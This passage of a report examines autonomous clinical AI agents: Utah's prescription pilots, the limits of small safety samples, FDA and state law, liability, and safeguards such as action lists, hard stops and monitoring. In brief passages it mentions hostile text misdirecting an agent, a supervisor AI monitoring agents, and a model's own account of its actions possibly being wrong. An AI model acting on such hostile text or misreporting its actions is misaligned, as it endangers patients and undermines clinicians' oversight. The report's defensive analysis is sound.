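The figures also give a first idea of how much physician time autonomy might save. If the escalation rate stayed the same in phase three, physicians would handle 280 escalated requests out of every 1,000 and check another 36 to 72 renewals, about a third as many cases as they see now. Their time would fall by less than their caseload, because the escalated cases are likely to be the complicated ones.

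### Agreement with physicians is not a patient outcome

Suppose the lisinopril patient tells the AI that her blood tests are up to date. The AI recommends renewal, and the physician, who sees the same answer, agrees. The pilot counts this as a success, even if her potassium is dangerously high. If a physician in another case insists on a blood test and it comes back normal, the pilot counts a disagreement, although the renewal would have done no harm.

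As the Kenyan trial of AI Consult showed, physicians can approve of a system's advice without patients measurably benefiting.

Utah has little direct evidence on patients so far. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the AI and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, but the office considers harm to typical users unlikely.

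A lack of harm reports is weaker evidence of safety than a search that finds no harm. The Kenyan researchers phoned patients to ask about harm. Under the Utah agreement, Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who collapses from a potassium problem would probably go to an emergency department, where staff may not think to tell the company that renewed her tablets.

The benefits are just as uncertain. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that not taking medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting the prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how much of the problem Doctronic solves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its early update that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. It had only anecdotes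 about things like round-the-clock access and help in several languages, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases.

To find out whether the service helps, the state would need to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. It could count days without medicine, hospital admissions and overdue tests. The office notes that nobody knows how the people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients. If they are younger or healthier, that could explain good results even if the service made no difference. Offering the service to a randomly chosen half of eligible patients would largely solve this problem.

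### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah's second pilot, with Legion Health, covers only renewals of psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. It excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The AI must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

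Doctronic's agreement, as signed, listed physician agreement as a benchmark but set no minimum. Under Legion's 98% standard, Doctronic would have failed its first phase with either 91% or 97%. The comparison is a little unfair, since Doctronic covers many more kinds of drugs and some of its physicians' objections were requests for more information. But Utah should at least publish the figure it expects from Doctronic, as it did for Legion.

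*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added three pilots in October 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will assess patients who need pelvic floor therapy and give them exercises. Nolla Health goes furthest, because its AI will diagnose acne and write a patient's first prescription for it. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

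A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal. A patient renewing lisinopril already has a clinician's diagnosis and has taken the drug before. Nolla's AI has to diagnose the patient's skin condition and choose a treatment, so it can make mistakes that a renewal service can't.

The state has kept the possible harm small by limiting what the AI can prescribe. The AI can prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. It must stop or escalate if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the treatment unsafe. Patients can also ask for a free video visit with a physician at any hour.

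Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, reports that Nolla will introduce the service in three stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the conditions for this type of pilot:

- **Stage 1:** two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Stage 2:** physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. To reach this stage, the company must show at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI over hundreds of cases, without one missed hard stop.
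- **Stage 3:** physicians check at least 10% of cases each month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which every prescription again needs a physician's approval. Outside auditors will examine the AI's decisions and test its safeguards.

Requiring two physicians for every case corrects a weakness in Doctronic's data. The state can measure how often the two physicians agree across all patients, and whether the AI agrees with them as often. The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, which is defensible because a poor choice between two acne creams does little damage. However, a single percentage gives that error the same weight as a failure to recognise an infection. Over 300 cases, the AI could be wrong in 15 disagreements and still pass, so the state also needs to examine what those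 disagreements were about.

### What a few hundred cases can reveal

A stage can end without a serious event even when the risk is substantial. If each prescription has a chance *p* of causing one, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* prescriptions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no events is the one at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*.

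| Cases without a serious event | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) | Possible events per 10,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be close to zero. But 250 clean cases are too few to distinguish a very safe system from one that seriously harms one patient in a hundred. They also provide nowhere near enough evidence for Oskowitz's claim to Politico, quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

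In phase one, even this limit applies to the AI and the physician together. If the AI recommends ten dangerous renewals and the physician stops all ten, the record shows no harm. To assess the AI alone, the state has to count the recommendations that would have caused serious harm without the physician's review, and the accuracy of that count depends on how well the physician recognises them.

Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops has a similar limitation. Most patients shouldn't trigger a stop, so their cases can't show whether the AI misses the ones who should. If 20 of the first 300 patients are pregnant or otherwise ineligible and the AI stops all 20, it could still miss as many as 14% of such patients in the long run. Nolla could get a better estimate by testing the AI on several hundred invented ineligible patients before it treats real ones, though real patients may hide or not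 know the facts that should stop a prescription.

Reviewing every case after the AI has acted, as Doctronic plans to do in phase two, is better for finding uncommon mistakes. An error that affects one prescription in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 cases. A reviewer would see each occurrence, though perhaps after the patient had taken the tablets.

The same error is much harder to find with sampled review. It would occur ten times in 10,000 prescriptions, and a 10% check would include one of those errors on average, with about a 35% chance of including none. If reviewers recognised only half of the errors they saw, they would find about one for every 20,000 prescriptions issued. A company that issued 500 prescriptions a month would need 20 months to reach 10,000, while Utah's agreements initially last no more than 12 months.

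## What does the law allow an agent to decide, and who is liable for harm?

Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions in Utah only because the state suspended some of its rules. Such an agent is normally subject to federal law, under which the FDA regulates some medical software as a device, and to state law, which reserves prescribing for licensed people. Both restrict software that acts far more than software that advises a clinician.

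### The exemption for decision support

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support from device regulation through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA (2026) explains in its guidance how it applies the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
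2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The rule about images and signals depends on how raw the data is. Software that calculates a potassium level from a laboratory instrument's electrical response is a device, but software that reads "potassium 4.0" in the health record can be exempt. Likewise, a radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but the scan does not. MIRA, which received written reports, would pass this criterion, while an agent that reads CT scans for HealthAgentBench would fail it. Current agents' abilities also drop most sharply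 when they have to interpret raw data instead of written findings.

The exemption covers only software for professionals. The FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers a device. The exemption also excludes software that replaces or directs a professional's judgement.

### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA's 2022 guidance exempted software from regulation as a device only if it offered clinicians a list of options. Software that gave "a single, specific, selected output" counted as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The law firm Covington notes that developers apparently had to list several options even when only one made clinical sense.

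The FDA relaxed this position on 6 January 2026 and re-issued the guidance on 29 January. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. As Covington notes, the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute. The software is still legally a device, so the agency could reverse this policy without Congress.

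The concession is narrow. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, pair examples that qualify with close variants that do not:

| The FDA would not enforce device rules | The FDA would still regulate it |
|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
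| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic back pain | Does the same for back pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment |

Covington criticises the FDA for not defining when only one option is "clinically appropriate". For the lisinopril renewal, that depends on how often the clinic requires potassium tests. The same recommendation could qualify in a clinic that tests every year but be hard to defend in one that tests every six months.

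### Why the clinician must be able to check

The FDA requires independent review because of automation bias. When a doctor can check a recommendation, the doctor's own judgement is supposed to protect the patient. Otherwise the software has in effect made the decision, and somebody should test the software before patients depend on it.

To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, which data it needs and which patients it suits. The software should also show what is unknown about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. For lisinopril, that would mean displaying the date of the potassium test. The FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

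Urgent decisions fail this criterion because the clinician has too little time to check. Software that raises an alarm when it detects possible sepsis in a patient's data therefore remains a device. Covington sees little practical change because the 2022 guidance also excluded urgent decisions, though under the criterion about recommendations.

The weakness of this approach is that software can meet the criterion by enabling a doctor to do something, whether or not the doctor does it. Even if a developer supplies every item the FDA recommends, a busy doctor could still approve each draft after a glance. Showing sources doesn't guarantee a good check either, since citations seemed to make CORA's wrong answers more convincing. The exemption is reasonable for a tool that a doctor consults about a hard case, but much less reasonable for one that produces a long queue of drafts.

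### Applying the criteria to an agent

The FDA did not write the guidance with agents in mind, and Covington notes that the agency does not address AI-generated prescription renewals. The classifications below are therefore inferences from the four criteria.

| Level | What the lisinopril agent does | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Shows the doctor the old potassium result and lists a renewal and a blood test as options | Exempt, if the doctor can see the date and the testing rule |
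| Prior approval | Drafts one renewal for the doctor to sign | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules if no other option is appropriate |
| Review afterwards | Sends the renewal, which a doctor reads that evening | Device |
| Sampled review | Sends the renewal, which a doctor will probably never read | Device |

Prior approval is the hardest level to classify. Several of the FDA's examples of acceptable single recommendations specify that a professional should review, revise and finalise the output, which is much like a doctor signing a draft. But if both renewing and testing first are defensible, a single draft looks more like a directive. The developer could avoid the problem by drafting both orders and letting the doctor choose, since the FDA's exempt examples include sets of orders "for an HCP [health care professional] to choose from".

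An agent that sends the prescription itself has replaced the doctor's judgement. A doctor who reads the case that evening can correct the decision but did not make it. The criteria don't distinguish between reviewing cases afterwards and reviewing a sample of them.

A developer can still sell an agent that is classified as a device, but generally has to meet the FDA's requirements, which for riskier software include authorisation before sale. UpDoc went through this process before its software could give patients insulin-dose instructions.

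### State prescribing law and the FDA's silence

Federal law requires a licensed practitioner's prescription for prescription drugs and leaves licensing to the states, which license people. An agent that drafts a renewal for a physician complies with these rules because the physician prescribes. An agent that sends the renewal itself is arguably practising medicine without a licence. *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Zinsmaster, 2026) lists this among the chief legal concerns about Doctronic. Utah addressed it by making exceptions to its laws on licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing.

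Utah can waive only its own laws. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reports that in January the agency declined to comment and called the issue outside its regulatory purview.

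That position is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own guidance. The FDA regards software that makes treatment recommendations to patients as a device, and Doctronic's AI questions patients, decides whether their treatment should continue and tells them the result. A possible defence is that renewing a prescription is medical practice, which states regulate. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, described such products to Politico as "devices — maybe you could call them devices" that claim to practise medicine. He said Utah would handle the state's side and leave the FDA to work out its own.

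If the FDA stays out, each state decides how much evidence is enough, and other states could require less than Utah did. Doctronic's founders told Politico they were talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, and were also considering a national route.

The FDA's restraint also gives companies little security. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, told Politico that it might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might eventually require the technology to comply with its rules. In the second case, a company that had expanded into ten states expecting the FDA to defer could be selling an unauthorised device in all of them.

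The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. Although the bill would legalise AI prescribing nationally, it is stricter than Utah's current practice in one way, because Doctronic would need the FDA's authorisation as well as the state's.

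### ADVOCATE

ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, is trying to get AI agents through FDA review in a programme called ADVOCATE, which starts with heart failure. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* describes agents that would adjust patients' appointments, medicines, diet and exercise on their own and involve the care team when necessary. The agency argues for this autonomy on the grounds that cardiologists are scarce, with none in nearly half of US counties.

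Heart failure suits the purpose because good treatment requires many small decisions. Clinicians introduce four drug classes and raise the doses over months, checking kidney function, blood pressure and laboratory results at each step. Atman Health (2026), one of the companies involved, cites patient registries in which only about 1% of eligible patients were taking target doses of at least three of these classes.

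In September 2026 ARPA-H chose the teams, committing up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will each build an agent for patients. Stanford will build a separate AI supervisor to monitor those agents. The supervisor will first filter out unusual behaviour, then apply rules, then use a more thorough auditing agent that gives its reasons claim by claim. Duke University will test the agents across five health systems and rural sites. Kaiser Permanente plans randomised trials and "shadow-mode" use, in which an agent typically runs alongside normal care without affecting it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

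The agents' developers must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts, or by around September 2028. Hughes (2026), in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*, notes that the funding could create an approval pathway for later clinical AI. Even if the FDA refuses authorisation, other developers might therefore learn what evidence it expects.

Two of the designs prevent the language model from making the final clinical decision. Updoc's agent can talk freely with the patient, but every action must pass a set of rules built by clinicians before it takes effect. Atman uses a language model to read records and hold conversations, while a separate program with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria determines treatment. Atman's chief executive, Rahul Patel, says a language model should not have permission to act on "reasoning nobody can examine".

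This makes the decisions easier for a regulator to inspect, and the same inputs should always produce the same answer. But if the language model passes on an eight-month-old potassium result as current, the program will apply a correct rule to the wrong number. Rahul Deo, Atman's medical chief, acknowledges that in heart failure one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium. Atman's account is a press release and gives no results from patients.

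ADVOCATE makes the FDA's position on Utah look stranger. Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, publicly supports the programme and wants regulators, developers and clinicians to work closely on rules for patient-facing agents. The FDA is helping to design oversight for an agent that adjusts heart drugs while leaving Utah to oversee one that renews them. Renewals may justify lighter rules because they carry less risk, but that does not explain why the FDA would apply none.

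### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU regulates clinical agents under both its Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, and the AI Act. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the device rules require an outside body to assess it before sale. The device rules generally require this for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so software that only advises doctors can be high-risk. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for recommendations that a doctor can check. An agent that only books appointments would probably not be high-risk.

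The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, which would include the lisinopril agent. For uses that the Act lists separately, they start on 2 December 2027. Triage of emergency patients is one of these uses, so an agent that decides who should be seen first in an emergency department could face the duties eight months sooner.

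Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, add that oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

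Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each clinical action in advance. A hospital could argue that review afterwards is proportionate for renewing unchanged prescriptions, provided someone can reverse a bad renewal in time. That argument would be harder to make for a drug that can cause harm with the first dose. The hospital's duty to support the overseer also matters, because one doctor who is given hundreds of drafts a day cannot oversee them properly.

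The UK is still revising its rules. In September 2025 its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. The commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, co-authored the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

### Who is liable at each level

A patient harmed by an agent could sue the clinician or hospital for negligence, or the developer for selling a defective product. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so the table shows how ordinary liability principles would probably apply.

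| Level | Clinician | Hospital or clinic | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Liable for a careless decision, including careless reliance on bad advice | Answers for its employees and for choosing or maintaining the software badly | Can be liable for a defect, but will argue that the clinician decided |
| Prior approval | Liable for a carelessly signed order, whoever drafted it | Also exposed if it left too little time to check | Has a weaker defence if the draft hid the error |
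| Review afterwards | Liable for a careless review, if a careful one would have prevented the harm | Exposed for letting the agent act first | Cannot blame a clinician for the original decision |
| Sampled review | Rarely liable for a case that never reached them | Also exposed for checking too few cases | Cannot blame a clinician for the original decision |

Liability moves away from the clinician as autonomy increases, and the largest shift comes when the agent starts to act without approval. American courts often apply the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a drug or device maker can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The rule assumes a doctor stands between the product and the patient, so the developer loses one of its best defences if its agent sends a prescription without a doctor's involvement.

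Patients don't necessarily gain from this shift. Negligence suits against doctors are familiar, but proving that a language model is defective may require technical records that only the developer holds. American courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats it as one and covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the developer was careless. Courts will be able to presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

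The type of FDA review a device receives also affects liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval through the agency's most demanding route blocks many state-law claims over a device's safety. Clearance through the lighter route, which relies on similarity to an existing device, generally leaves those claims open. Injured patients could therefore find it harder to sue over an agent that passed the stricter review.

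Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. The policy gives patients a source of compensation, within its limits. But a patient would still have to show that the renewal caused the harm, which is difficult if nobody recorded a potassium level at the time.

### Retinal screening as a precedent

The company now called Digital Diagnostics accepted liability for the diagnostic performance of IDx-DR, its autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, and bought malpractice insurance. In 2018 the FDA authorised the system for use in primary care without a specialist reading the images. It photographs the retina and recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. In the trial behind the authorisation, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes, it detected about 87% of those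 with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

It makes sense to hold the developer liable for the system's mistakes because a family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph cannot catch them. The developer knows the error rate, can improve the software and can spread the cost of claims over every patient screened. These reasons apply equally to an agent that acts without approval.

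But IDx-DR's developer took on a risk that it could measure. The system answers one question from one kind of image, and a trial had tested it on that task. A patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight, but the next annual screening gives another chance to find it. Doctronic's AI covers many drugs and relies on patients' own accounts, so neither the company nor an insurer can estimate its errors as accurately. A developer that accepts liability will also want strict limits on use. If a clinic used IDx-DR on patients outside its authorised group, for instance, the developer could reasonably refuse liability for the result.

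Based on this precedent, regulators could require developers of other agents to accept liability for their agents' decisions within a defined scope before those agents may act alone. If a developer refuses because it cannot predict the losses, that is evidence that the scope is too wide.

### Answering for actions one does not control

Clinicians do not expect liability to shift as clearly as the table suggests. Mache and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany by video between November 2025 and February 2026, for 30 to 45 minutes each. Participants from both professions expected to remain responsible for what an agent did. One physician said they could not tell a patient, "The AI did it, not me." The nurses talked more about practical matters, and one pointed out that patients would complain to the staff even about decisions the staff had not made.

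Participants also expected supervision to become a job in itself. They thought agents could take over documentation and scheduling, but staff would have to check the agents' work. A nurse worried about never being "fully 'done'", because the agent would keep working after she had finished her own tasks. Mache and colleagues conclude that professionals cannot reasonably take full responsibility for actions they cannot observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct.

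Most participants were imagining agents they had never used, so the study records their expectations and cannot show how often staff are blamed for an agent's mistakes. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional networks, which may have attracted people especially interested in AI. They also began each interview by describing agents as systems that start and coordinate actions themselves, which could have steered the conversation towards control. Still, 25 detailed interviews are a reasonable way to learn why clinicians worry about responsibility, and participants raised the difference between advice and action unprompted.

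Their expectation matches the law best under prior approval, where signing makes a clinician answerable. It is probably too pessimistic for sampled review, since a court would struggle to find a nurse negligent for a renewal she never saw. But she might still have to explain it to the patient, and her employer could discipline her for failing to notice it. A hospital can reduce that risk by stating in advance who is responsible for choosing the agent, for monitoring it and for each clinical decision, and by giving those people the power to stop the agent.

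## Which limits on autonomy are recommended, and for which tasks?

Most published recommendations would let an agent search records and flag problems by itself but require a clinician's approval before it changes a patient's treatment. They differ on tasks in between, such as answering messages, arranging referrals and adjusting doses. Few of the recommendations are based on trials.

### The AMA's four questions

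On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, released a framework for agents that perform clinical functions. A summary that Kallur co-wrote for the National Law Review, a legal news site, lists four questions that the AMA wants healthcare providers to ask:

1. What clinical function does the agent perform? The answer should cover the task, its intended use, the patients and the setting. Functions range from documentation and monitoring to triage, recommendations and diagnosis.
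2. What shows that it can perform the function, and what happens if it fails? Providers should look at performance, safety, clinical benefit, uncertainty and whether the evidence fits their own patients. The worse a failure would be, the more rigorous the review.
3. What may the agent do, and under what conditions? Providers should define its permitted actions and the oversight it needs.
4. Who is responsible for the risks and outcomes? The answer should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

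The lisinopril agent's function might be to renew unchanged doses for adults at one clinic. The evidence would come from a test on that clinic's records, including patients whose potassium tests are overdue. The agent might then renew a prescription on its own if the patient's last potassium result is less than six months old. The developer would be responsible if the agent misread dates, and the clinic would be responsible for choosing the six-month limit.

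The AMA's central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Providers should keep revisiting the questions about evidence and authority as they monitor the agent. The agent could therefore gain autonomy if it performs well, or lose it if it gets worse after a software update.

The AMA's test for responsibility would help doctors who must approve drafts in bulk. A doctor who gets 20 seconds per draft can do little to prevent harm, so more of the responsibility should fall on the hospital that set the pace. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, presents the four questions as a guide to liability and licensure. But the framework is not binding and its questions have no pass marks, so two hospitals could answer all four honestly and give the same agent very different powers.

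The framework is also hard to reconcile with the AMA's other statements. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies meant to ensure that AI supports physicians' judgement rather than replacing it. In August it wrote that physicians remain responsible for navigating uncertainty and balancing competing risks. These positions are consistent if agents can earn authority only over tasks that need little judgement, such as renewing an unchanged prescription. But the October framework includes diagnosis, and the principle of earned authority sets no obvious limit on the authority agents can earn. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* avoids that problem by setting red lines that stay fixed regardless of the evidence.

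### Sorting tasks by risk

Other proposals are more specific about tasks. The most detailed comes from Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, a commentary on primary care by researchers in Japan. They observe that fluent text makes errors harder to find. They call the time clinicians spend checking it a "verification tax", which falls on doctors by default. They propose that advanced practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners, check most AI output first and pass the consequential cases to a physician.

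The scheme sorts AI outputs by the harm a mistake could do. Messages to patients carry low to moderate risk, and a nurse checks each one against the record, removes invented facts and adds warnings about dangerous symptoms. The nurse also checks draft notes before a physician signs them. When routing patients with minor complaints, the nurse may act only within a written protocol. Physicians decide on diagnoses, and prescribers decide on any change of medicine. Orders, prescriptions and referrals carry the highest risk, so the software must prevent the AI from placing them.

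Dinc and Ardic mainly distinguish between preparing a decision and carrying it out. An agent may query the record, retrieve guidelines, calculate scores and write structured reports, but a clinician must review any diagnosis or treatment recommendation before it reaches the patient. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* is more permissive, describing agents that "execute or propose" actions within a permitted scope, including sorting messages and coordinating referrals.

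The table compares these proposals with what US regulators have already allowed.

| Task | Level with most support | Where the proposals disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting results from the record | Sampled review | No clear disagreement |
| Flagging an abnormal or missing test to staff | Sampled review | No clear disagreement |
| Drafting a visit note | Prior approval | Miura and colleagues want a nurse's check before the physician signs |
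| Answering a patient's message | Prior approval | **Disputed:** Miura and colleagues forbid sending any message unreviewed, while the nephrology roadmap lets agents sort messages within a permitted scope |
| Arranging a referral | Prior approval | **Disputed:** the nephrology roadmap lets agents coordinate referrals, while Miura and colleagues reserve them for physicians |
| Renewing an unchanged prescription | Prior approval | **Disputed:** Utah plans to let agents do this with later review |
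| Adjusting a dose within set limits | Prior approval | **Disputed:** Dinc and Ardic require consent for each warfarin change, while the FDA has cleared UpDoc to give patients insulin doses |
| Making a diagnosis | Advice only | **Disputed:** Utah plans to let one agent diagnose acne |
| Starting a drug | Prior approval | **Disputed:** Utah plans to allow acne creams and gels |

The levels in the middle column are interpretations, because the proposals use different scales and none covers every task. For example, "sampled review" for collecting results assumes somebody still checks occasionally whether the agent finds the latest values.

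Miura and colleagues list events that send a case to a physician whatever the task, such as a message that implies a new diagnosis. This makes their scheme more useful than a plain ranking of tasks, which would miss much of the danger because risk varies within a task. For example, a reply about parking and a reply about chest pain are both messages to patients.

Using nurses as the first reviewers is harder to assess. A nurse who has known a patient for years may notice that a diet sheet is useless to someone who can't cook. But nurses can also be misled by fluent text, and a physician who knows a nurse has checked a note may read it less carefully. If each catches half of the errors independently, a quarter get through, but the share could be close to half if the physician relies on the nurse. Miura and colleagues acknowledge that without protected time the scheme would only move the burden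 from doctors to nurses.

### What each safeguard can stop

Task-specific limits on autonomy work only if they are enforced. Several safeguards enforce them in different ways, and each leaves a gap that another has to cover.

A **permitted-action list** names everything the agent may do, and the ordering software refuses the rest. It protects against an agent exceeding its scope, including when hostile text has misdirected it. If the list contains only lisinopril renewals, no message from a patient can make the agent order an opioid. But the list can't prevent the agent from renewing lisinopril for the wrong patient.

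**Dose limits** catch some mistakes within the list. If the limit for lisinopril were 40 mg a day, the software would block a prescription for 100 mg that should have been 10 mg. It would still allow 40 mg for the same patient, which is four times too much. A limit on how far the dose can change from the last prescription would catch that error.

A **hard stop** blocks a normally permitted action when a particular fact is present or missing. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, so a recorded pregnancy should stop the renewal, though this doesn't help if the pregnancy isn't in the record. The software can also block a renewal when there is no potassium result from the past six months, an omission that a hurried reviewer would probably overlook.

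**Escalation thresholds** determine which of the remaining cases go to a clinician. Dinc and Ardic suggest thresholds based on the agent's confidence, but these miss errors the agent makes with high confidence. Miura and colleagues rely on observable events, such as repeated contacts from the same patient. A patient who writes a third time about dizziness would reach a doctor even if the agent rated all three messages harmless. Using both would catch more of the agent's errors, though each added trigger sends more cases to staff.

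In a **silent trial run**, like the shadow-mode use that Kaiser Permanente plans, staff compare the agent's decisions on live cases with what clinicians did. This can reveal faults that appear only in one hospital's data before they affect patients, and it might have caught the Epic Sepsis Model's faults. When the agent and the clinician disagree, a third person has to judge which decision was right. A silent run also can't show how patients would have fared under the agent's decisions, or how staff will behave once they rely on the agent.

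**Action logs** record what the agent read and did, and which version of the software ran. Miura and colleagues would also keep the original draft and the nurse's edits. A log doesn't prevent the first error, but it can limit the number of people affected. If an update broke the sorting of dates, the clinic could find every patient whose prescription the agent has renewed since the update. The surrounding software should write the log, because a model's own account of its actions may be wrong.

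**Rollback** restores an earlier version of the software, deletes false entries from the agent's memory and reverses actions where possible. It is useful for faults that repeat, but does little once a patient has taken the medication. A clinic could allow more time to correct errors by holding non-urgent prescription renewals for a few hours before sending them to the pharmacy.

**Monitoring** is meant to detect a gradual decline in an agent's usefulness. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* calls this "silent failure" because the system keeps running as it gets worse. It recommends minimum standards for detecting the decline, including separate results for each patient group and a response agreed in advance. Dinc and Ardic add measures that a clinic can count every week, such as the number of alerts and how often clinicians override them. A falling override rate could mean that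 the agent has improved or that doctors have stopped reading the alerts. Planting known errors in the alert queue would show which.

**Withdrawal** means returning the agent to prior approval or switching it off. A clinic should decide beforehand what will trigger it, such as one serious injury or a set number of missed hard stops. The clinic also needs staff who can take over. If an agent handles 10,000 renewals a year and a careful check takes three minutes, withdrawal adds about two hours of work to every working day. A clinic that has reassigned those staff hours will be tempted to keep running an agent it has doubts about.

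### UpDoc and insulin

UpDoc combines several of these safeguards. Many adults with type 2 diabetes inject a long-acting insulin once a day. The right dose differs between patients, so clinicians start low and raise it over several weeks based on the patient's blood sugar before breakfast. But the next appointment may be months away, and the dose stays too low in the meantime.

UpDoc uses the patient's reported readings to give the next dose without anyone's approval, but only within the targets and limits that the clinician sets. It doesn't decide who needs insulin, and it stops when a case falls outside the plan.

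Under such a plan, a clinician might set a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL, a starting dose of 10 units and a ceiling of 30. While readings stay above the target, the system adds two units every three days. The size of these steps follows a common rule in American guidelines, but the other numbers are invented. A reading of 65 is dangerously low, so the system stops raising the dose and contacts the clinic. If the patient is still above target at 30 units, the system also stops, because the patient may need a different drug.

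The ceiling matters because a limit on single steps can't stop small increases from adding up. If a faulty meter always reads too high, the system will make ten increases in 30 days, each correct according to its rules, and triple the dose.

The clinician in this example approves one rule instead of ten separate changes. This is the main advantage of bounded autonomy, because a clinician can think carefully about one plan but probably won't do so for ten routine requests to add two units. Bounded autonomy works for insulin because patients measure their blood sugar every morning. A plan for lisinopril would be harder to write, since patients can measure their blood pressure at home but usually not their potassium.

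Nayak and colleagues published a small trial of this approach in 2023. They randomly assigned 32 adults from Stanford's primary care clinics to either a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin or standard care for eight weeks. Patients with the assistant reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for standard care. Thirteen of the 16 patients with the assistant achieved good glucose control, versus 4 of the 16 in standard care.

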